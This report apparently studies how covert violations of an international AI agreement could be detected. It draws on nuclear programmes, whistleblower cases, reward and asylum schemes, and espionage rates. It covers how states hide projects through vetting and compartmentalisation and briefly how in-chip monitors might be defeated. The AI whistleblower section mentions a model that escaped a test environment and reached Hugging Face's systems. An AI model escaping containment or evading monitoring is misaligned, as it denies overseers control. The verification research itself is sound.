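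Armscor took over weapon production in 1979. In the early 1980s it employed about 100 people on the programme, of whom about 40 worked directly on weapons and 20 built the devices. By 1989 the workforce had grown to 300. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) gives larger figures, about 400 people at any one time and 1,000 overall, probably because they include work outside Armscor. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, said that fewer than "five or ten people" had oversight of the whole programme, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa’s Nuclear Autopsy*.

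Only people born in South Africa with no other citizenship could receive top secret clearance. The leading politicians, officers and scientists also belonged to the Afrikaner Broederbond, a secretive nationalist society. People who share such convictions can all keep quiet for the same reason. In the earlier calculations, this possibility weakened the evidence from silence.

The weapons building, known as Circle, stood deep inside a vehicle testing range, behind a sign reading "Workshop". Managers refused to put sophisticated communications equipment on its roof in case intelligence agencies noticed it. Staff moved uranium at night. Armscor posted soldiers along the route but removed them after their presence made local people curious and one demanded to know what was happening.

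This secrecy slowed the work. Circle had to make many parts itself, and redesigning and retesting them took years. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, adds that Armscor's engineers did not understand nuclear physics, while the scientists who had designed the first device were shut out of Circle. Many of these scientists lost interest in secret work that offered them no career. Kelley, who inspected the programme for the IAEA, found that it delivered no usable weapon between 1982 and 1988. A serious safety defect, limited money and confused goals also contributed, but the case supports Baccara and Bar-Isaac's argument that dividing up information makes an organisation less efficient.

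No member of the weapons team is known to have exposed the programme. The discovery of its test site in the Kalahari did much more damage to its secrecy. Engineers had dug two deep shafts there for an underground test, and a Soviet surveillance satellite found the site on 30 July 1977, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. US intelligence confirmed it within weeks, and foreign pressure led South Africa to cancel the test. Enger (2008) notes in *South Africa’s nuclear weapons programme* that South Africa could have hidden the equipment, but at considerable expense, and thinks the government probably judged discovery unlikely.

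A human source outside the vetted team may have helped. Dieter Gerhardt commanded a naval base near Cape Town and spied for the Soviet Union until his arrest in the early 1980s. He later said that Soviet officials had shown the United States evidence of the programme in 1976, a year before the satellite discovery. His account is of limited value because it rests on what a Russian told him, but it illustrates how an officer outside a secret project can threaten its secrecy without having passed its vetting.

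After 1977, foreign experts mainly wanted to know how far South Africa's programme had advanced. Dan Smith, who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute when it published Kelley's study, writes in the preface that most analysts in the 1980s and into the 1990s assumed the programme existed. Pabian says the discovery of the test site removed most doubts about South Africa's intentions and capabilities. Yet the country built its bombs after that discovery, completing its first full device in 1979 and most of the others in 1988 and 1989. The small team failed to keep the programme's existence secret, but it hid the number, location and design of the weapons well enough for work to continue.

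South Africa also dismantled the weapons in secret. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989, and an expert committee advised him not to publicise the arsenal or its destruction. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 without having to declare its past weapons work. By that September, all the weapons uranium had left Circle.

IAEA inspectors soon suspected what had happened because South Africa declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Western intelligence had also told them about a building once used to test the bomb's core. Reports of the stock reached the press, and the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement, pressed for an explanation. De Klerk announced the programme on 24 March 1993. His government had kept the dismantling officially secret for almost three years, but the leftover bomb material had made its denials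 hard to maintain.

### What one insider could add

Chang Hsien-yi's work for the CIA is the clearest example of one trusted person ending a weapons programme. He was deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which did both civilian research and work that could support a bomb. The United States had pressed Taiwan in the 1970s to stop suspicious activities, and needed to know whether it had complied. The CIA recruited Chang in the 1980s and took him out of Taiwan in January 1988. Washington then demanded an end to the programme, and Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. Chang has said that he acted for the good of Taiwan's people.

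The response was fast because of American influence as much as Chang's evidence. Taiwan relied on the United States for arms and nuclear fuel, so Washington could make demands that would have had little effect on the Soviet Union. Chang was also an informant for years, rather than a whistleblower who made a single report. A source who stays in the programme can answer follow-up questions and report whether work has stopped as promised, but has to deceive colleagues and security officers throughout.

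The Israeli case shows that a much less senior person can provide similarly detailed evidence. American spy planes photographed the Dimona nuclear complex in the Negev desert soon after construction began. When the United States challenged Israel about it in 1960, Israel replied that the reactor was for peaceful research. US scientists visited several times in the 1960s but did not find the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons.

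Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site for about nine years. The *Sunday Times* put the site's workforce at about 2,700, with roughly 150 people allowed into his part of it. Israeli security officers had questioned him about his political activities, but he still took some 60 photographs inside before losing his job in 1985. The newspaper published his account on 5 October 1986. By then Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, but too late to recover the photographs. An Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

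According to the Wisconsin Project, Vanunu also said it was common knowledge at Dimona that South African scientists came there on exchange programmes. If so, compartmentalisation had not stopped staff from noticing visitors and talking about them. But neither government confirmed the exchanges, and the Institute for Science and International Security found that the available evidence suggested Israel had not significantly helped with South Africa's weapon design, so investigators who hear of a secret through staff gossip can still be wrong about its nature.

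These cases do not support the claim that small programmes are especially likely to be betrayed. Pasechnik and Kamel came from very large organisations, while Vanunu was one of about 150 people in a restricted plant. Chang's institute had many staff, but it is uncertain how many understood its weapons purpose. South Africa's much smaller core has no known defector. The disclosure formula would predict this pattern if people were similarly loyal across programmes, but one small team without a known defector is weak evidence about other small teams.

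### Satellites, stolen files and an exile group

Syria's secret reactor is a different kind of case because no member of the project is known to have come forward. Syria began building it near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help, and enclosed it in a plain building that hid its shape from satellites. US analysts had noticed the building by 2006 but could not tell what it was for. Israel obtained photographs of the interior in 2007. David Makovsky reported in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that Israeli agents had copied them from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna.

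If that report is right, a small and loyal group lost its secret because one member carried it on a computer. Vetting him more thoroughly would not have helped if he did not intend to disclose anything. This supports the earlier point that computer intrusion can work when whistleblowing and recruitment fail.

Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, about six years after construction began and apparently shortly before it could operate. Despite the long delay before discovery, there was still time to respond, because a reactor takes years to build and cannot produce plutonium until it runs.

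On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group with an open political motive, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The source of the group's information remains disputed and may have been a foreign intelligence service. The group described the site as a fuel production plant. That December, independent analysts used commercial satellite images to identify it as a probable centrifuge enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors confirmed this when they visited in February 2003.

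The report was wrong about the purpose of the building at Natanz, but it gave the right location, which was enough to expose the plant. It came about two years after construction began and 17 years after Iran started work on centrifuges. Iran did not yet have to declare the plant, because its safeguards rules required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Its earlier undeclared experiments with nuclear material did break the rules, and inspectors uncovered them by following up the discovery of Natanz.

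These cases and the Kalahari test site show how often a physical object was central to exposure. But insiders and physical evidence could rarely substitute for each other. Satellites could find a large building in Syria or Iran, but someone had to explain what was inside through photographs, documents or a visit. In Iraq, inspectors used import records to challenge officials and then documents to correct their answers. A verification regime that combines sources can accept a vague report from a person because it has other ways to check the report.

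### When outsiders believed the evidence

Physical evidence can remain ambiguous for decades. On 22 September 1979, an American satellite detected a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean far south of Africa. Its sensor for the electromagnetic pulse had failed, so it could not confirm the signal. According to Enger, a US expert panel concluded in 1980 that the flash probably had another cause, but many scientists rejected this finding. The CIA told the National Security Council in June 1980 that there had probably been a test, probably involving Israel and South Africa, according to the Wisconsin Project. South Africa has always denied carrying out a test. A credible participant with documents might have resolved the dispute, but none came forward.

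Governments believed Pasechnik but struggled to act on what he told them. Britain and the United States challenged Soviet leaders privately in 1990, and Soviet hosts gave evasive answers when Western experts visited several institutes in January 1991. Alibek's defection in 1992 corroborated Pasechnik's account. That year, three years after the first detailed disclosure, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. Even after his admission, foreign teams never gained access to Russia's main military biological sites.

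The opposite mistake occurred in Iraq. Kamel told UN interviewers in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the Gulf War. In August 2002, US Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection to argue that defectors had often revealed more than inspections. He did not mention that Kamel had said the weapons were destroyed. A large US-led search after the 2003 invasion found that Kamel's statement was essentially correct.

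Another source, code-named Curveball, had told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States presented his claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and he later admitted inventing them. Western governments gave too little weight to a senior insider's accurate statement and too much to an informant whom American officials had not been able to question properly. In both cases they favoured what they already suspected.

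Doubts can remain even after a government voluntarily admits to a secret weapons programme. After de Klerk's announcement, the ANC continued to question the programme's cost and whether the government had accounted for all its uranium. Some of this was hard to check because officials had destroyed many documents before inviting inspectors in. According to Kelley, the IAEA revisited the programme's main sites in 2004 but did not conclude until 2010, 17 years after the announcement, that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use.

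### Programmes that nobody discovered

Hagen's objection to Grimes, that a sample of exposed secrets omits the ones people kept, also applies to weapons programmes. The table would not include a government that cancelled a small project and destroyed the records, or one whose project is still secret. The nine cases show that exposure is possible and how it happened, but not what share of violators are never exposed.

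The omission also makes secrets seem shorter-lived than they are. Suppose 100 programmes start at the same time and each has a 5% chance of exposure every year. They would stay hidden for about 20 years on average. But a historian who counted after 20 years would know of only the 64 or so that had been exposed, and those would have stayed secret for an average of only nine years. The table's median of 16 years is therefore probably too low an estimate for all secret programmes.

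Small projects are the most likely to be missing from the record, since they leave fewer traces and fewer people who could describe them later. In 2000, South Korean scientists enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in an undeclared laboratory experiment. The government revealed it in 2004, after accepting broader reporting duties to the IAEA. There was no evidence of a weapons programme. There was also no secret factory for a satellite to find, so the experiment might never have become known if the government had not declared it.

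Political change can partly correct the sample. South Africa decided to disclose its programme shortly before the end of white minority rule, and the collapse of the Soviet Union allowed Alibek and others to describe its programme. After Iraq's government fell, investigators searched the country and questioned officials. Researchers could compare all governments whose archives later opened, whether or not anyone had suspected them of running a secret programme. This would include programmes that escaped exposure at the time, but archives omit whatever officials destroyed or never wrote down.

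### Where AI differs from a bomb programme

Nuclear weapons require industrial facilities that are hard to hide. The Manhattan Project's construction camp at Hanford housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy. South Africa needed far fewer people, but still had to enrich uranium, dig test shafts and store hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade material. A hidden data centre with thousands of AI chips also needs a building, power and cooling, so satellites and supply records may help a Verifier find it.

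That advantage largely disappears if the violator uses a declared data centre for a prohibited task, because the building looks the same from above when its chips train a different system. Research on better algorithms can use far less equipment, judging by Scher's figure of fewer than eight H100 chips. The South Korean laboratory may be a better comparison for such work than Hanford.

Nuclear material also remains after the work ends. Inspectors suspected South Africa because of its uranium stock, and IAEA inspectors found uranium particles in Syria even after the government cleared the bombed site. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. An AI project leaves logs and model files, which staff can delete, and its chips can return to lawful work. But an insider can also copy the files. AI Frontiers notes that a model's weights, the numbers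 that let it run, may take up terabytes but are trivial to copy for anyone with unrestricted access. An engineer could therefore leave with more conclusive proof than Vanunu's photographs, if the project's security allowed it.

The greater difference between weapons programmes and AI projects is speed. If half of all secret programmes came to light within 16 years and the risk never changed, the chance of exposure would be about 4% in any one year and 2% over six months. The figure for an AI project could be higher, because data centres are conspicuous and computer networks offer more opportunities for theft. It could also be lower, because the historical sample omits secrets that were never exposed. Governments were able to stop Taiwan's programme and destroy Syria's reactor despite long delays in detecting them, but detection that slow would come too late for a training run that finishes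 in a few months.

Vetting may also be a greater handicap for an AI project. South Africa could restrict clearance to people born there because a basic bomb required a modest team using old technology. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China, AI Frontiers reports, so a US project that excluded all of them would lose much of the available talent. Isolation like that at Los Alamos could drive others away. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told the publication that top engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. A government willing to restrict their other options could keep them more easily, although coercion might also give some of them a reason to talk.

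## Whistleblowers: case studies and reward programmes

Few people have exposed secret weapons programmes, so little can be learned from their cases about who comes forward and why. Many more cases come from companies and public agencies. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 of these to help governments design a whistleblower programme for AI. Baker is also the lead author of the paper that proposed the six verification layers.

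### Who reports wrongdoing

Beri and Baker picked their cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy organisation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic articles to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives for reporting it.

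The paper gives a range where the evidence was unclear. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers certainly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the retaliation rate is 57–67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Apparent moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
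| Whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| First report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | At least 67% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Final report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Organisation had more than 10,000 employees | 57–73% |

Most of these whistleblowers had a lot to lose. Their average age was 45, and roughly 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%, and at least four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies.

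The high share of moral motives may be overstated, because whistleblowers have an interest in presenting themselves well. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case and by looking at colleagues who had the same information but stayed silent. They also cite Kesselheim and colleagues, who found that integrity, justice and altruism were the leading motives among pharmaceutical whistleblowers, even though they stood to receive 15–25% of any money the government recovered. Moral motives were often mixed with others, and only 7% of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied definitely had no other motive.

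The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, most of whom became famous for them. It leaves out those who gave up after a warning, those whose reports nobody acted on, and the much larger number who knew something and never spoke. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the disclosure rate for the models. The bias towards famous cases probably also explains why so few sought anonymity, since a named person makes a better news story, although Beri and Baker think stress may also have impaired some people's judgement. In addition, 73% of the cases occurred in the United States, whose press and courts give whistleblowers options they would lack in many other countries.

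### A team that approves of the project

If moral objections drive most whistleblowing, a violator gains a great deal by recruiting people who don't object to the violation. An engineer who believes the agreement is a rival power's trap may see breaking it as a patriotic duty. The 30 cases cannot show how often such a person would report a violation, because ordinary employers do not choose staff based on whether they would approve of future misconduct.

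The cases give some reasons to doubt that selection would be enough. At least six of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, so involvement does not guarantee silence. Intelligence was the most common industry in the sample, with six cases, including three from the NSA, whose employees hold security clearances. At least ten people had a grudge, which can develop years after recruitment and may be unrelated to the project's purpose. An AI researcher whose best results must stay unpublished might lose interest in the project, as many of South Africa's weapons scientists did, or come to resent it.

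Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their own organisation, a pattern that would help a violator. An employee of an ordinary company can still go to a regulator if a manager ignores the complaint, but in a covert state project the complaint would alert security staff, who could isolate the employee before the Verifier heard anything. If half the potential informants in a small team exposed themselves this way, the chance of a disclosure to the Verifier would fall by about half. Staff therefore need to know about an outside channel, and trust it, before they start to have doubts.

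Most of the whistleblowers acted quickly by the standards of weapons programmes, but the one-year figure covers only the time from discovering wrongdoing to first mentioning it to anyone. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. A prohibited training run could finish in far less time, and compartmentalisation could delay its discovery.

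Three deterrents recur in the cases: fear of retaliation (43–83%), social pressure (47–77%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%). All three are likely stronger in a small group under surveillance, where colleagues know each other well and few people could have made a given report.

### Regular visits to a secure building

Baker and colleagues designed a scheme for employees who cannot safely use a phone or a computer to contact the Verifier. It would work as follows:

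1. The Prover names the employees whose work is relevant. The Verifier checks the list against publications and social media, tests whether people know what their jobs would require, and compares the number of staff with what is normal for such work.
2. The Prover periodically sends these employees to a building that the Verifier has physically secured, perhaps near their own offices. Because everyone on the list has to go, a visit does not mark anyone as an informant.
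3. All visits last equally long, so that a whistleblower who has more to say does not stand out.
4. During the visit, employees read the Prover's declarations about their own work, such as training code or the division of computing capacity between projects. One representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The Verifier takes away only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files that shows whether the Prover has made the same claims elsewhere.
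5. An employee who finds a discrepancy describes it in general terms and suggests where to investigate, but does not hand over models, data or code. The two sides agree beforehand what the Verifier may ask, so employees can tell the Prover if an official presses them for trade secrets.

Reading the declarations counters compartmentalisation more than any other part of the scheme, because even an engineer who suspects nothing may notice that a project they worked on is missing from them.

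The type of violation affects how much of a small vetted team the visits reach. If a government secretly misuses a declared data centre, the engineers who run it belong on the list, and leaving them off would look odd. Being listed would give them regular access to a room without surveillance. But a loyal engineer could use the visit to repeat a false story, and a frightened one might not believe the room was safe.

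A team at a hidden site would never appear on the list. Baker and colleagues note that if the Prover sends an incomplete group or impostors, its members could expose the deception. This helps only if some of them know that colleagues are missing. The visits would then reach people at the edge of the project, such as former teammates who wonder where a talented researcher has gone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would add a different check by allowing the parties to monitor the employment of researchers with relevant experience. If a group of specialists disappeared, the Verifier would have a starting point for investigation.

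Some kinds of specialist are so few that the Verifier could meet most of them. A violator who wants to defeat monitoring devices inside chips would probably need hardware security researchers, and one academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200, including graduate students. The Verifier could offer most of the leading ones a confidential meeting, whether or not the Prover had listed them as relevant.

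Visits for everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC and the cloud company Amazon Web Services each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues suggest sending mainly the most relevant staff and leaving the others to use anonymous internet tools, which may be adequate for people whom nobody watches closely. That would save money, but builders, buyers and maintenance workers would get the fewest visits, and they may be the people a violator has vetted least.

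### What rewards can buy

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known reward programme. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) by the law firm Debevoise. Beri and Baker report that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Awards reached about $600 million in 2023 but only $60 million in the 2025 financial year. Debevoise suggests that closer scrutiny of claims may partly explain the drop. Whatever the cause, anyone considering informing on a government would have to trust that officials would still honour the offer several years later.

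Money was a motive in 27% of the 30 cases, but this probably understates what rewards could do, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that might have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report, though the experiments conflict on whether payment also weakens moral motives. For AI, Beri and Baker suggest paying a higher percentage than the SEC does unless the sanctions are very large, because informants may give up exceptional careers. They mention OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They also say the reward should not exceed the sanction, because an employer and an employee could then arrange a violation together and share the profit.

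The SEC's reward model does not transfer easily to an agreement between states. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the money it collects from a company, and no regulator can collect a comparable fine from a powerful government. The Verifier would have to set aside its own money and decide in advance how much a disclosure was worth.

Eligibility rules could also exclude the most valuable informants. Debevoise notes that people involved in the crime cannot receive an award under the US Justice Department's pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers. Almost every member of a small vetted team would be involved. A similar rule in an AI agreement would restrict payments to people at the edge of the project, such as a supplier's accountant who notices an unusual order. To recruit informants from the core team, the Verifier would have to pay accomplices, including people who had helped plan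 the violation, and offer them some protection from prosecution.

Even then, someone under constant surveillance could not spend the money at home without attracting attention. A large reward is therefore useful to members of the core team mainly if they can leave the country, though it could be enough by itself for a contractor who already lives abroad.

### Asylum for informants and their families

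Baker and colleagues include asylum among their possible incentives but do not discuss relatives. The draft treaty requires parties to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents that guarantee safe passage, and coordinate secure transit. It also protects close associates who helped with the disclosure or are at risk because of it. These provisions matter because a government that cannot reach an informant may still be able to pressure them by imprisoning a parent or child. Beri and Baker propose a narrower national measure, the S visa, which the United States can grant to foreign informants.

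*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines asylum guarantees with reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. The rating concerns how soon governments could set up a programme. Nobody has data on how many members of a screened team would use it.

Asylum is most useful to people who already travel or live abroad. A violator that remembered Pasechnik's defection on a foreign trip might keep its AI researchers at home. The Verifier's secure building could shelter an employee who refused to go back to work, but their family would still be outside, and the Prover would know immediately who had talked. For a closely watched team, asylum therefore depends on getting several people across a border before anyone notices.

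The 30 cases support Baker and colleagues' doubt that such incentives would overcome a determined effort to secure loyalty. They show that people accept severe personal consequences to report something they think is wrong, but provide little evidence about whether people would report something they think is right.

### Guarding against false reports

Rewards and asylum give people a reason to invent violations. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the agency had only 30 to 50 employees to sort through them. They argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often false tips succeed. If innocent companies were regularly punished, they would expect a fine whatever they did and would have less reason to obey the rules.

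In the earlier example of a 30-person team, there was an 8.6% chance of a true report over three years and a 5% chance of a false one. If rewards tripled both the insiders' disclosure rate and the chance of a false report, the chance of a true report would rise to 24%. A report would then raise the Verifier's suspicion from 10% to about 21%, slightly less than the 23% without rewards. The Verifier would learn of more real violations, but only if it could investigate three times as many false alarms.

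Paying only for independently confirmed claims removes much of the incentive to lie for money, but it favours people who can identify something checkable, such as a building or a shipment. Asylum is harder to make conditional on proof, because the informant may need protection before anyone has checked the story. The draft treaty's condition is that the information be credible and given in good faith, which would cover an honest mistake. This matters a great deal for a surveilled team member, who may have seen only one part of a compartmentalised project and so cannot be certain that it breaks the rules. It also helps suppliers and other outsiders, whose information is likely to be even less complete.

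### AI whistleblower law at the end of 2026

Some employees of AI companies have already taken risks to speak out. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

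California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report violations of the law or warn of a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so it would miss many of the engineers, contractors and suppliers who might notice a covert project.

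In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees, and prohibits retaliation against them. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

The US Congress is considering several proposals but has not yet adopted a whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the present gap with the OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.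 It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House of Representatives passed its version in July but the Senate's version stalled. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill without a formal vote. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November. It would give people six years to bring a claim but offers no financial rewards.

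A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). This could weaken parts of SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that lawmakers were still seeking to add measures on chip exports to the year-end defence bill. Lawmakers will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

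### When the violator is the state

All these laws rely on the government to protect employees from their employer. They would help if an AI company broke an agreement that its government wanted to keep. If the government ordered the violation, an employee who used the official channel would be reporting the project to the people responsible for it. The employee would have to seek remedies, such as reinstatement or compensation, in that government's courts, and telling a foreign Verifier might count as espionage.

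This gap can be wide even in democracies. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. A government could put a covert project outside both laws by running it as a secret defence programme.

Domestic whistleblower protection still helps people who live outside the violator's territory. A covert data centre may need chips, cooling equipment or software from several countries. An employee of a Dutch supplier who reports a suspicious order can rely on Dutch and EU law, even if the buyer's government objects. Again, this protects people at the edge of the project but not the vetted team.

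A treaty could try to make disclosure to an outside body lawful everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) leaves each state to establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers, including those who go to a trusted international body. A violator could satisfy that wording by passing a law it did not intend to apply. The later draft treaty is stricter. It cancels confidentiality agreements that prevent protected disclosures, forbids prosecuting or imprisoning whistleblowers or restricting their travel, and treats mistreating them as a violation in itself.

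A government that is already cheating might also ignore those duties, but that could be harder to hide than the project itself. If an engineer who has visited the Verifier's building every few months stops coming, the Verifier can ask to see that person and treat a refusal as grounds to investigate. This works only for employees the Verifier already knows, so someone recruited straight into a hidden team could disappear unnoticed.

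## Vetting and surveillance: the record of security services

Intelligence agencies and armed forces already use most of the measures that a violator of an AI agreement would need to keep its work secret. They investigate people before giving them secrets, limit what each person can see, watch staff at work and imprison those who talk. Some vetted employees have disclosed secrets anyway, and how often they did so is a rough guide to how well these measures prevent disclosure.

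### Americans who spied after passing a background check

The fullest public data come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the capture of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses PERSEREC's database to describe 209 people who committed espionage or closely related offences. Most gave, or tried to give, national defence secrets to a foreign government. Others leaked to the press, worked as undeclared foreign agents, broke export controls or stole trade secrets.

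| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a security clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Continued for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| Sole or main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Sole or main motive: loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Sole or main motive: a grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 |

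At least 138 of the 209 held a clearance when they began spying, so they had passed a background check. This figure doesn't show whether the checks work, because people without clearances see fewer secrets worth passing on, and the data include no unvetted people with the same access for comparison.

A background check of a person's past cannot detect motives that develop later, as they did for some of these people. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained new recruits, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994 and blamed a costly divorce. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, resented his retirement terms, took classified Navy documents with him and later tried to sell them for $100,000. Ten others had lost their access and relied on memory, which is why former staff still count as knowing insiders.

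Checks can also miss an existing intention to spy. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes while she was a part-time student and trained her in 1985. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for 17 years, until her arrest in September 2001.

For a Verifier, the most encouraging figure is the number of spies who volunteered. Herbig records how 207 spies started: 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30.

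The authorities caught 54 of the 209, about a quarter, before they had passed anything. The other 155 succeeded at least once, and 117 of them continued for at least a year. The true success rate is probably higher, because the list omits spies who were never caught. A Verifier might need only one message, so surveillance of this quality would reduce the disclosure rate much less than good selection could. Surveillance may also deter some people from trying, but they do not appear in the data.

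The FBI caught several would-be spies by posing as the buyer. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, left secret files in a park for undercover FBI agents he believed were Russian. A violator's security service could impersonate the Verifier in the same way, and fear of this might keep people from reporting violations. The secure building that Baker and colleagues propose would help, since staff would meet the Verifier's officials there in person.

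All these figures come from a country where courts restrict surveillance. A government with fewer legal limits could watch its staff more closely, though people trusted by the Soviet and Iraqi governments still defected.

### From cases to a yearly rate

Calculating a disclosure rate requires a count of everyone who could have spied. Official estimates put the number of Americans with clearances at about 4.2 million in 1983 and 3.2 million in 1993 (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2011). The total reached 5.15 million in October 2013 (FAS, *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million*, 2014).

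In the 1980s, 50 people with clearances began spying, an average of five a year. With 4.2 million people cleared, the rate was 1.2 per million per year. Between 1990 and 2015, another 37 began spying, or about 1.4 a year. If the cleared population averaged 4 million over that period, the rate was 0.36 per million per year.

The fall between the two periods does not show that vetting improved. The end of the Cold War removed the main buyer of American secrets, and some people who began spying after 1990 had probably not yet been caught by 2015.

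At either rate, a team of 30 would almost certainly keep its secret for three years. But known cases give only a lower bound on how often cleared people disclose secrets. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly cases the government has not made public and others it has not uncovered. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, became a Cuban agent in 1983, and US authorities did not unseal her indictment until 2013.

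The denominator also includes millions of people with little to reveal. *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2020) counts 4.24 million people eligible for access to secrets, but only 2.95 million had access. Restricting the count to Top Secret clearances corrects for this a little. Of the 37 people who began after 1990, 26 held Top Secret clearances, as did about 1.4 million Americans in 2010. That gives a rate of about 0.7 per million per year, twice the rate for all clearances.

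Narrower groups give much higher rates. In 2013 NSA director General Keith Alexander told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had access like Edward Snowden's (The Washington Times, 2013). If Snowden was the only one of them to disclose secrets in ten years, the rate was 100 per million a year. This overstates the risk for administrators in general, because that group and decade were chosen because of his leak. The four known Soviet sources at Los Alamos imply a rate ten times higher.

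| Group | Known cases | Rate per million people per year | Chance of a disclosure in three years, 30 people | Chance of a disclosure in three years, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearances, 1980–89 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All clearances, 1990–2015 | 37 | 0.36 | 0.003% | 0.05% |
| Top Secret clearances, 1990–2015 | 26 | 0.7 | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| NSA system administrators, over an assumed ten years | 1 | 100 | 0.9% | 14% |
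| Los Alamos | 4 | 1,000 | 8.6% | 78% |

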